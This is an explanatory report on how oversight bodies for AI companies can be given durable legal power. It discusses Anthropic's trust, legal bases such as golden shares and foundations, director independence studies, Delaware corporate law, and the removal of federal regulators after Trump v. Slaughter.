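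If two of the trust's four directors and the three other directors vote for a launch the trust opposes, the board approves it by five votes to two. The trust can remove the two directors, but its side would still lose by three votes to two. To win by four to three, it must also elect two replacements who share its view. If one of the empty seats is the one that needs extra approval, whoever gives that approval can keep the board tied at three votes each by withholding it. The chief executive then decides if the old tie-breaking rule still applies.

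All of this would have to happen within two weeks, yet the trust went more than four months without filling Kreps's seat. The delay may have been justified, since suitable people without conflicts of interest are scarce, but in an urgent dispute the trust would need candidates who had already agreed to serve.

Even if the trust won the vote, management could refuse to obey. The board could respond by dismissing Amodei, but the staff would then decide whether to accept the decision, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Amodei might also have the support of a founders' company that controls most general votes.

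The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular launch. It is better suited to changing the board over several years, by filling it with directors who take safety seriously and replacing those who ignore it. Managers who know the trust can do this may be more careful even if it never removes anyone. But this influence depends on danger building up slowly enough for the trustees to notice and respond.

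### If founders and employees want the trust overruled

The trust's designers also worried that trustees might misuse their power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or the directors, but with the directors only until the trustees could elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

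The public did not know how large a shareholder vote was needed to override the trust. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, made this one of its main complaints. The complaint was reasonable, since a trust that 60% of the votes can override is much weaker than one that takes 95%. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found part of the answer in the company's charter. Changing the trust's rights in the charter required a shareholder vote that reached a "Transfer Approval Threshold" and the consent of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two of the three whom the trust was due to elect could block a change. But a separate trust agreement also governed the trust, and it might have offered an easier way to change the trust's powers.

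By October 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust. The Class T share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement. In June, when Anthropic first filed confidentially for a listing, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but pointed to the investors' power to end it by supermajority.

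The listing introduced a different way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concluded that the founders can do so "with the employees". The founders would first have to agree among themselves, which takes four of them while all seven remain. Employees would then have to consent through Class E shares, which carry a vote on specified protections but no general vote. The founders hold no Class E shares, so they cannot give that consent themselves.

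The strength of this protection depends on the exact employee vote required. Anyone assessing the trust should take that figure from the final prospectus, not commentary. According to the S-1, the terms of each class are in its sections "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock". It would also help to know whether the trustees get notice of such a vote and time to argue their case, and whether the vote can reverse a single decision or only change the trust's powers.

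Even a very high threshold might not help much. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter against their board in 2023, so a rule requiring 90% of the staff to agree would not have protected the directors.

There are good arguments for giving employees this role. They know more about the models than investors do, and many may have joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety. A formal vote is also more orderly than a threat of mass resignation. If the founders turned against the trust over a release that frightened the staff, employees could protect the trust by refusing their consent.

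But in the more likely dispute, founders and employees would be on the same side. They would have built the model together, and many employees would have stock options that gave them a financial interest in launching it. The old supermajority had a serious flaw, since it let investors overrule the trust for the sake of their returns, but most investors did not work for the company. The new route protects the trust better against a shareholder revolt but leaves it more exposed to the managers and staff whose decisions it is supposed to check.

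Anthropic has also planned for Class T disappearing or ending up with someone who does not share the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions would preserve the directors' duty to balance different interests, but not an independent body to choose them.

### Who could go to court

Few parties could sue if someone broke the trust's rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a 2023 account by the trust's designers, which said the rules could be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. A company whose managers were evading the trust would be unlikely to sue over it. Large, long-standing investors might have the right to sue, but in a dispute over a delayed product they could easily side with management. OpenAI's agreement with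 California is stronger on this point because it gives a public official a contract to enforce.

Outsiders can now read Anthropic's charter and prospectus, which they couldn't do for most of the trust's history. On 7 October, the trust agreement and a voting agreement were still private. The trust agreement governs the trustees and probably contains the terms for ending the trust. The trust also appears to be a party to the voting agreement. loops warned that the voting agreement could oblige the trust to elect directors in a certain way, and thought both documents might become public during the listing. Anyone checking the trust's independence should look for them among the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its S-1. If the voting agreement does bind the trust's choices, the right to elect four directors gives it less power than the charter suggests.

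### Pressure that does not need votes

Amazon, Google and the chip companies that hold Class N shares can still influence Anthropic through contracts. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Other suppliers' agreements cover when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

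Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, almost all for computing. It expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, so it could afford to hold back a model for some weeks. A year-long pause would be much harder because its total commitments came to roughly $900 billion. Management would tell directors about those bills whether or not the suppliers had a vote.

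In the S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it, management also told investors that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. Trustees who wanted Anthropic to pause alone would be opposing a position that new shareholders had relied on when they bought their shares.

There is no publicly known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, won arguments in private, or stayed quiet when they should have objected. The trust could make its record easier to judge, without revealing any secrets about the models, by reporting each year how often it advised against a management decision and what happened next.

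## Choosing a legal basis that the company cannot amend away

Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, and the OpenAI Foundation's board can give up the shares its control depends on. Before drafting any other rule, the designer of an oversight body should ask who would have to agree for the body to lose its powers. The table lists legal bases from weakest to strongest.

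| Legal basis | Who creates it | Who can undo it | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Management | Management, at any time | Almost none |
| Board committee | The board, by resolution | A majority of the board | Directors' time and slower decisions |
| Contract | The company and another party | Both parties together, or the company alone if it will pay damages | Legal liability and less freedom to change plans |
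| Special share | Shareholders, by amending the charter | Shareholders, but only with the holder's consent if the charter requires it | Harder deals, and perhaps a lower share price |
| Separate trust or foundation | Owners who hand over shares or votes | Its own trustees, within the limits of its deed and the law | Owners lose control for good |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company, usually in return for an approval | The company and the authority together | Disclosure, legal bills and exposure to politics |
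| Statute | A legislature | A legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Compliance, though competitors pay too |

The order is approximate. A contract gives little protection if the other party never enforces it, and a trust that holds only a special share, as Anthropic's does, is no safer than the charter that defines the share's rights. Designers can also combine several bases. OpenAI's safety committee is a board committee, but a contract, special shares and agreements with two attorneys general support it.

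Companies rarely volunteer for the options in the lower half of the table. They tend to accept them when they need something in return, so the timing of the request matters almost as much as the drafting.

### Promises a company can withdraw

Google's outside council on AI was based only on company policy. Google's president of global affairs announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight outside members were to discuss problems such as facial recognition at four meetings that year, but the announcement gave them no power to block a product or demand information.

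One member resigned within days. Thousands of employees then circulated a petition to remove another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over comments about transgender people and immigration, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the top of its original post saying it was ending the council.

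Google ended the council when it had barely begun, because of a dispute over its membership rather than an unwelcome ruling. The company didn't need a vote, a notice period or anyone's consent, so it could have ended the council just as easily for blocking a product.

The managers of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted something stronger and negotiated for years for an independent legal structure because of the sensitivity of their research. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google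 executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Independence from Google would not by itself have given DeepMind an overseer, since DeepMind's own managers would have gained the freedom. DeepMind's failure to gain independence is more useful as a lesson in timing. It had its best chance to insist on a separate structure in 2014, when Google wanted to buy it. By 2021, Google owned DeepMind, was paying for its losses, and had little reason to give up control.

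In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Google called this an expanded role. Three engineers told Fortune anonymously that they thought power was moving to headquarters in California and the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Either way, Google could reorganise DeepMind without asking anyone outside the company.

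### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. European governments have used golden shares more than the United States has, according to S&P Global. It quoted a former Justice Department official who said it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

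The US government got one in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan was buying US Steel. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* prohibited the takeover unless the companies signed a national security agreement and kept to it. US Steel then issued a single Class G share and wrote the holder's consent rights into its charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces part of the text, and Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) summarises the rights. US Steel needs consent to:

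- amend its charter, apart from changes that the security agreement foresees;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments it has promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or other production sites before 18 June 2035;
- cut employees' base salaries.

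The first of these protects the others, which shareholders could otherwise delete. The charter also makes any listed action void if the company takes it without consent, whereas under an ordinary contract a company might act anyway and pay damages. Voiding works well for a merger or a charter amendment, which need legal recognition to take effect, but it would do nothing about an AI model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of strangers had already downloaded.

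The share was first tested within months, and the threat of using it was enough. US Steel told workers at Granite City that the plant would close in November 2025, though it would go on paying them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned the chief executive that the administration would not allow it, and the company backed down on 19 September, according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Bernard, 2025, *White House confirms use of 'golden share' to intervene at Granite City*). Continuing to pay the workers gave US Steel no obvious way round the clause, because it covers idling a plant as well as closing it.

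An AI oversight body should not expect such an easy win from the same wording. US Steel told its workers about the closure well in advance, which gave the government time to object, but a company can start a risky test in its own laboratory without telling anyone. The government could also have accused US Steel of breaking the agreement that the takeover depended on, whereas a private trust with an identical share would have had to sue.

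The holder of a consent right can also use it for their own ends. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* explains that US Steel's charter requires consent from Donald Trump or his representative while he is president, and from federal agencies afterwards. Newsio reported the view that this makes little practical difference, because those agencies work for the president anyway. Trump used the share to keep a factory open, which was one of its purposes. But a president with a similar share in an AI company could refuse to approve a merger until the company dropped a safeguard the government disliked. The AI company's charter can reduce that risk by stating the grounds on which the holder may refuse consent.

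Besides consent rights, the share gives its holder the power to appoint one of US Steel's directors. Trump used that power in a letter of 20 November 2025, in which he also chose a Commerce Department official to exercise the share's other powers. A director appointed this way may hear of a plan before the company announces it.

One drawback of the golden share agreement is that it complicated union negotiations at US Steel and a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, according to *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a Bloomberg Law article republished by Portside. US Steel and the union still reached a deal in November 2026, with $4.5 billion of investment in unionised plants, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

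### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, many founders have given a controlling stake in their company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main task is to preserve the business. Such foundations control about a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies. The gift is irrevocable, so the founder's heirs cannot sell the company, and the foundation has no owners to demand dividends. The foundation's board cannot dissolve it while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt. A public agency checks that the foundation obeys the law and its charter, and must approve decisions risky enough to threaten its survival.

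Unlike a golden share, these rules address the danger that the overseer might surrender its own powers. A Danish foundation's board can lawfully give up much less of its power than the OpenAI Foundation's board can.

This structure has serious drawbacks. The founder loses the company, and the new owner is reluctant to dilute its stake, so the company has to pay for much of its growth out of profits. That suits a brewery better than an AI developer with enormous computing bills. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* that US law imposes heavy penalties on foundations with a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business. American designers would therefore need a trust or a type of charity that falls outside the rule.

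Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, against 10% of the rest. Part of this gap is misleading because a founder might typically set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed young never joined the foundation-owned group. But among companies that reached the age of 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by 60, against 80% of the others.

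The advantage is less clear against family businesses. After accounting for size and profitability, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often foundation-owned and family-owned companies closed or were sold. They also warn that founders may choose foundations for companies that already plan for the long term, in which case the ownership did not cause the stability.

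That study looked at how long companies last and did not test how well they perform. Other work on Danish companies finds that foundation-owned ones are commonly about as profitable as the rest, but grow more slowly and take fewer risks. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a review chapter from Oxford University Press, adds that foundation-owned companies do more research, carry less debt and have steadier earnings. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while staying financially competitive.

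This is good evidence that a company can prosper under an owner who takes no profit, but poor evidence that such an owner will stop managers from doing something lucrative and dangerous. The Danish foundations exist mainly to keep their companies in business, and a general rating for social responsibility is a weak predictor of how one of them would handle an unsafe product.

Foundation owners do act when business goes badly. Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 fewer executives a year than comparable companies, but this difference disappeared in the year after a loss (+0.016). The pattern was not statistically clear among larger companies.

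In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, to replace most of the company's board. The company had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted faster change than the sitting directors did. This showed that the foundation had real control, but it used that control to make the company more competitive. An AI overseer would have to use the same power to make its company accept a competitive loss, and the staff and other investors would be much less likely to go along.

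### Entrenched overseers and entrenched founders

Every protection in this section would also protect an oversight body that turned out to be lazy, foolish or corrupt. Companies controlled by Danish foundations do about as well as others, even though the foundations' boards choose their own successors, are not paid according to the company's profits, and cannot be removed by an outside vote. This is only partly reassuring, because a foundation that runs a company badly can see the damage in the annual accounts. A safety body that is too lenient may see nothing wrong until there is an accident, and one that is too strict may never learn which of the products it blocked were harmless.

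Even if the overseer is left weak, however, control of the company may already be entrenched in its founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. The company's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not about the release of AI models. Elon Musk controls nearly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets. If SpaceX's charter required an 80% vote to change the provisions protecting a safety body, Musk could change them alone.

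In the commentary *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026) defend founders' extra votes. Critics say that a founder who sells shares but keeps the votes no longer bears the full cost of bad decisions. Tian and Sonnenfeld reply that the classic danger in corporate governance was ownership scattered among millions of small shareholders, which left hired managers to do as they liked, and that a dominant shareholder can hold those managers to account.

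That defence is strongest when the controlling shareholder and the manager are different people, but Musk runs SpaceX himself. The argument is also about what is good for shareholders, who chose to buy the stock and can sell it, while an AI accident could harm people with no connection to the company.

A better response to the fear of bad overseers is to make the body's powers hard to change but let someone other than management replace its members. The powers can also be narrow, since a foolish body that can only stop a few specified actions will do less harm than one that can run the company. A review date helps too, as long as the powers continue unless an independent reviewer ends them. If they expire by default, management can just wait for that date. After June 2027, for example, US Steel will no longer need consent to close Granite City.

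### A drafting checklist

1. Require the oversight body's written consent for any change to its powers, as well as a shareholder vote that insiders cannot win alone. Measure the amendment threshold against all votes that exist, not just the votes cast. Protect the clause that sets the threshold in the same way, or a simple majority could lower the threshold first and abolish the body afterwards.

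2. Apply the same rule to every document that affects the body, including bylaws, trust deeds, voting agreements and support contracts. Require an outside party, such as a court or an attorney general, to approve any surrender of powers by the body itself.

3. Say that the consent right covers changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A merger can replace a company's charter without formally amending it, and a court may read a right to vote on amendments narrowly. Cover sales of major assets, exclusive licences and transfers of models or staff to an affiliate too, and make any successor adopt the body's powers before the deal closes.

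4. Forbid the company to issue shares that would weaken the body's votes unless the body consents. A foundation with 51% of the votes falls to about 41% if the company issues new voting shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones. A separate class of share with a fixed right to appoint directors avoids this arithmetic, but only if the company cannot create a rival class with the same right.

5. Require consent for any change in the place of incorporation, including a move within the same country. US Steel's clause on its legal home restricts only moves outside the United States, so by itself it would allow a switch from one state to another. For an AI company, such a switch could change the law that governs its directors, the courts that hear disputes and the public officials with power to intervene.

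## Appointing members and protecting them from removal

A company that cannot take away an oversight body's powers may still be able to choose who uses them. The usual safeguard is to require independent members, but studies of American boards suggest that directors who pass the standard independence tests still go easier on a chief executive who was in office when they joined or who shares their background. Members also need protection from dismissal, which a company can provide in a carefully drafted charter or trust deed. Congress mostly cannot give members of a federal regulator the same protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

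### Who chooses the members

A chief executive who picks the overseers knows the field's best experts, but can also avoid those known to cause trouble. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, criticised OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because the chief executive controlled its membership, yet the board relied on it for the information it needed to check him. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the group. That would block the worst choices, but a board that sees only the chief executive's candidates can only reject them one at a time.

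If sitting members choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, management has no vote, but nobody outside the body can correct a like-minded majority. Universities, scientific academies or public officials could appoint members with different views, but they may know little about AI and choose famous names or political allies.

It is safer to divide appointments among several parties. On a five-seat body, sitting members could fill two seats and three outside institutions could fill one each, so that no single appointer controls a majority. The company's management could point out a candidate's conflicts of interest but could not veto the candidate.

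The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Such a law would also need rules for appointing members, or founders could comply by filling the committee with friends.

### What counts as financial disinterest

Stock exchange rules on director independence are a poor model for an AI oversight body. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director can own shares and still count as independent, because the rules are meant to protect shareholders from managers, and owning shares gives a director a reason to side with shareholders. An AI oversight body may have to resist both groups. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations has a similar gap, because owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest when a director weighs profit against the public purpose.

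Members should own no shares or options in the company. The rule should also cover consulting fees, stakes in major suppliers and customers, and the company's donations to a charity that a member runs. It should cover stakes in competitors too, since a member who owns part of a rival could profit from delaying the company. Diversified funds are mostly harmless. If the company makes up 5% of an index and a member has $1 million in a fund that tracks it, a 10% fall in the company's share price costs the member $5,000.

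A member who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to please it. Banning members from working there for two years after they leave the body would reduce that incentive. But many of the people who can judge a dangerous-capability test already work for AI companies or hold shares in them, and strict rules will deter some of them from joining. The body could give recruits time to sell their shares before their first vote, and could hire experts with conflicts of interest as non-voting advisers.

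### Directors who pass the tests

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who were "co-opted", meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. The usual tests leave this out. Among American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010, just under half of the directors on the average board were co-opted.

As the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. The chief executive's pay also rose, without becoming more closely tied to results, and the company invested more. The number of independent directors who had been there before the chief executive was a better predictor of how strictly the board supervised the chief executive than the usual count of all independent directors.

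The two counts can differ greatly. Suppose a board has ten directors, eight of them independent, and six of those eight joined under the current chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual measure and 20% by the stricter one.

One objection is that good chief executives last longer, so more directors join while they are in charge and the board has less reason to fire them. The researchers controlled for how long the chief executive had served, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. The measure is also less useful at a company still run by its founder, because almost every director joined after the founder. At Anthropic, it would count a director chosen by the trust as co-opted, even though the chief executive did not choose that director.

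Directors' social ties to the chief executive also matter. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. It counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if they had at least two of six connections: the same university, military service, region of origin, academic discipline or main industry, or a link through a third person. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties were also considered. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to results and were quicker to replace poor performers.

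Neither study measured safety, and both rely mainly on correlations. But the results are a reasonable warning, because stopping a launch, like firing a chief executive or refusing a pay rise, is a decision that the person being supervised will resent.

A board that is distant from the chief executive may learn less from him. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive tells more to directors who are unlikely to use the information against him. Giving the oversight body its own sources of information is a better remedy than appointing the executive's friends.

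The payments company Block is an extreme example of what an independent committee may approve. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wanted to buy TIDAL, a music service part-owned by the rapper Jay-Z. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, the committee learned that TIDAL was failing financially, losing major contracts and facing a criminal investigation, and that no other Block manager supported the purchase. The committee still approved the deal, for $306 million. The court thought this seemed "a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, because the law allows independent directors to make bad decisions if they act in good faith.

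AI research is a small field, so barring people over any shared employer or university would leave few qualified candidates. A more practical rule would make members disclose such ties and reserve a majority of seats for people the current chief executive did not help choose.

### Terms, dismissal and vacancies

Long terms, especially staggered ones, protect members from pressure. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms, as Caputo notes. One of the seven seats comes up every two years, so if nobody left early, a president would need most of two terms in office to appoint a majority.

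A fourteen-year term is too long for AI, since a member who learned the field in 2026 would still be judging models in 2040. A single term of five or six years is a reasonable compromise. Members who cannot serve again have no reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. The drawback is that members leave just as they become experienced, but staggering their terms keeps them from all leaving at once.

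For-cause removal means that a member can be dismissed only for stated misconduct or incapacity. This protects members who make unpopular decisions, but it also makes foolish members hard to remove. The rules can reduce this problem by listing persistent absence as a cause, and the remaining foolish members will leave when their fixed terms end. Someone outside the company, such as a retired judge, should decide whether the cause is real. The member should receive written reasons, have a chance to answer them, and keep voting until the decision is made.

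A trust deed can include all of this, but Delaware law limits how far a company's charter can protect directors from removal. Shareholders can normally remove directors without giving a reason. In *In re VAALCO* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a charter clause that allowed removal only for cause, because all the company's directors stood for election every year. Such a clause is valid if the directors' terms are staggered. Alternatively, the charter can let a special class of shares elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

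The protection must also cover a member's committee seat. A board can usually change who sits on its committees by majority vote, so a director might stay on the board but lose a place on the safety committee.

Empty seats can weaken a body as much as bad appointments. If an appointer misses a deadline of, say, 60 days, the remaining members should be able to choose from a reserve list. Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, negotiated a contract with useful wording on vacancies. According to *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025), the board had to replace any of his chosen directors who left with another of his choices, and give his directors a proportionate number of places on every committee. He kept these rights while his share of the votes fell from 96.8% to 40.4%.

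A shareholder challenged the contract. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the bank in January 2026, mainly on procedural grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* (2026). Delaware had changed its law in 2024 to allow such contracts with shareholders. A trust that holds a special share could ask for the same two clauses.

### Special committees and the Cloudflare case

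Company law has long used independent directors to check powerful insiders. When a controlling shareholder or chief executive has a personal interest in a deal, the board can appoint a special committee of directors who have no such interest. The committee negotiates for the company and can refuse the deal. In return, the people behind the deal get protection from lawsuits.

Delaware used to fully protect a controlling shareholder's deal from challenges to its fairness only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders approved it. The Delaware Supreme Court (2024) confirmed in a case about the dating company Match Group that one approval would only shift the burden of proof, and judges would still examine whether the deal was fair. PLUS's *Delaware Legislature Rebalances Corporate Law* recounts that the court also required every committee member to be independent, rejecting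 the view that a majority was enough.

In March 2025, as companies threatened to leave the state, Delaware relaxed these rules. Most conflicted deals now need only one of the two approvals, though a controller who buys out the other shareholders still needs both. A committee must have at least two members, none of whom has a personal interest in the deal, and they must act in good faith and without gross negligence. If the committee meets those conditions, a court cannot block the deal or award damages. Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* and Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* describe the amendments. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in February 2026.

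The law also makes it hard to challenge a listed company's judgment of who is independent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* reports that a shareholder must present "substantial and particularized facts" to dispute the independence of a director who meets the exchange's standards. In the case it describes, *Ayers v. Foley*, overlapping board seats and joint investments in sports teams with the chairman were not enough. These ties resemble those that worried Hwang and Kim.

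Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, became a test of the new rules. Its co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, backed a restructuring that would let them sell about $3.6 billion of new shares without losing any voting power. Two shareholders alleged in lawsuits that the founders could have kept control with as little as 2% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). A special committee approved the plan, which Cloudflare called a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged.

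In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the plan with a preliminary injunction, before making a final finding. He found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to advance the company's interests, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. He accepted that the committee's members were independent and had not been negligent, but he was concerned that they might have had a "controlled mindset", meaning they worked hard to give the founders what they wanted and never seriously bargained against them.

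Critics think Laster has undone the 2025 law. Tian and Sonnenfeld argue in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (2026) that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing or deliberate wrongdoing, and that courts should assess it director by director. They say Laster relied partly on the board's use of Signal, a private messaging app, and on Prince's temper, and that neither shows anyone meant to do wrong. Their objection is serious, and Delaware's Supreme Court may agree with it. Laster allowed an immediate appeal, which was pending in late November.

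Laster's distinction is useful for judging an oversight body, whatever that court decides about liability. Members can own no stock, hire good lawyers, hold many meetings and still assume their job is to find a way to say yes. The minutes would show whether they considered refusing, asked for alternatives or won any change the founders disliked.

An AI safety committee would rarely face this kind of scrutiny in court. Shareholders could challenge Cloudflare's plan because the founders stood to gain something that other investors did not. A risky product launch usually benefits all shareholders, so it doesn't create that kind of conflict.

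Courts are also likely to defer to disinterested directors of a public benefit corporation. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (July 2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over a financing that gave two lenders control of such a company, because a separate legal protection covered the committee that approved the financing.

### Removal protection in US public law

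Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president, and since 2010 the Supreme Court has taken most of that protection away.

The first major case concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed its five members and could remove them only for good cause. The courts assumed that the president, in turn, could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. A small accounting firm that the board had inspected and criticised joined a lawsuit challenging this arrangement.

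In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that two layers of protection from removal gave the president too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' own protection but let the board continue, so the SEC could dismiss members at will. In 2021, under a Democratic chair, the SEC dismissed the board's chairman, William Duhnke. In 2025 his successor, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new Republican chairman.

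Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, had weaker protection. The president could dismiss them for almost any reason but had to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing either. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. A private oversight body's rules should therefore make an improper dismissal void, because a required procedure gives little protection if someone can ignore it and still remove the member.

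*Trump v. Slaughter* went much further. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are executive powers, which belong to the president, so he must be able to fire anyone who uses them on his behalf.

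On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The ruling in favour of Governor Lisa Cook was narrow. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case.

### Designing a federal AI regulator after Slaughter

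An AI commission that wrote binding safety rules, ruled on violations and took companies to court would resemble the FTC, and it could hardly claim a history like the Fed's. The president could probably remove its members at will, even if the statute protected them. A for-cause clause could even hurt the commission, since an AI company facing an order might challenge the clause in court to delay enforcement, as the accounting firm did.

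The majority's argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and a president elected to tighten AI rules would not want to wait years for a lenient commissioner's term to end. But a president who is close to an AI company, or eager to beat a foreign rival, could fire commissioners for blocking a single launch.

Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, detailed procedures, a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and supermajority votes. Carelessly drafted quorum or supermajority rules could backfire at an AI regulator. Suppose a five-member commission needs three members to act and the president fires three. The commission can then no longer block a launch if companies may launch unless it objects. If companies need a licence first, the firings stop every launch, and the industry will press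 the president to fill the seats.

A supermajority rule should count all the seats, including empty ones. Suppose a five-member body needs four votes to approve a dangerous model. If a president fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot approve one. If the rule required only four-fifths of the members present, those three could approve it by themselves. Congress could also let fewer members order a temporary halt than are needed to approve a model.

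Another option is to separate investigation from enforcement. The *Slaughter* majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An inspectorate that reported to Congress could test models and publish its findings, with much less risk that the president could dismiss its head. It could not order a company to stop, so another agency or a court would have to act on those findings.

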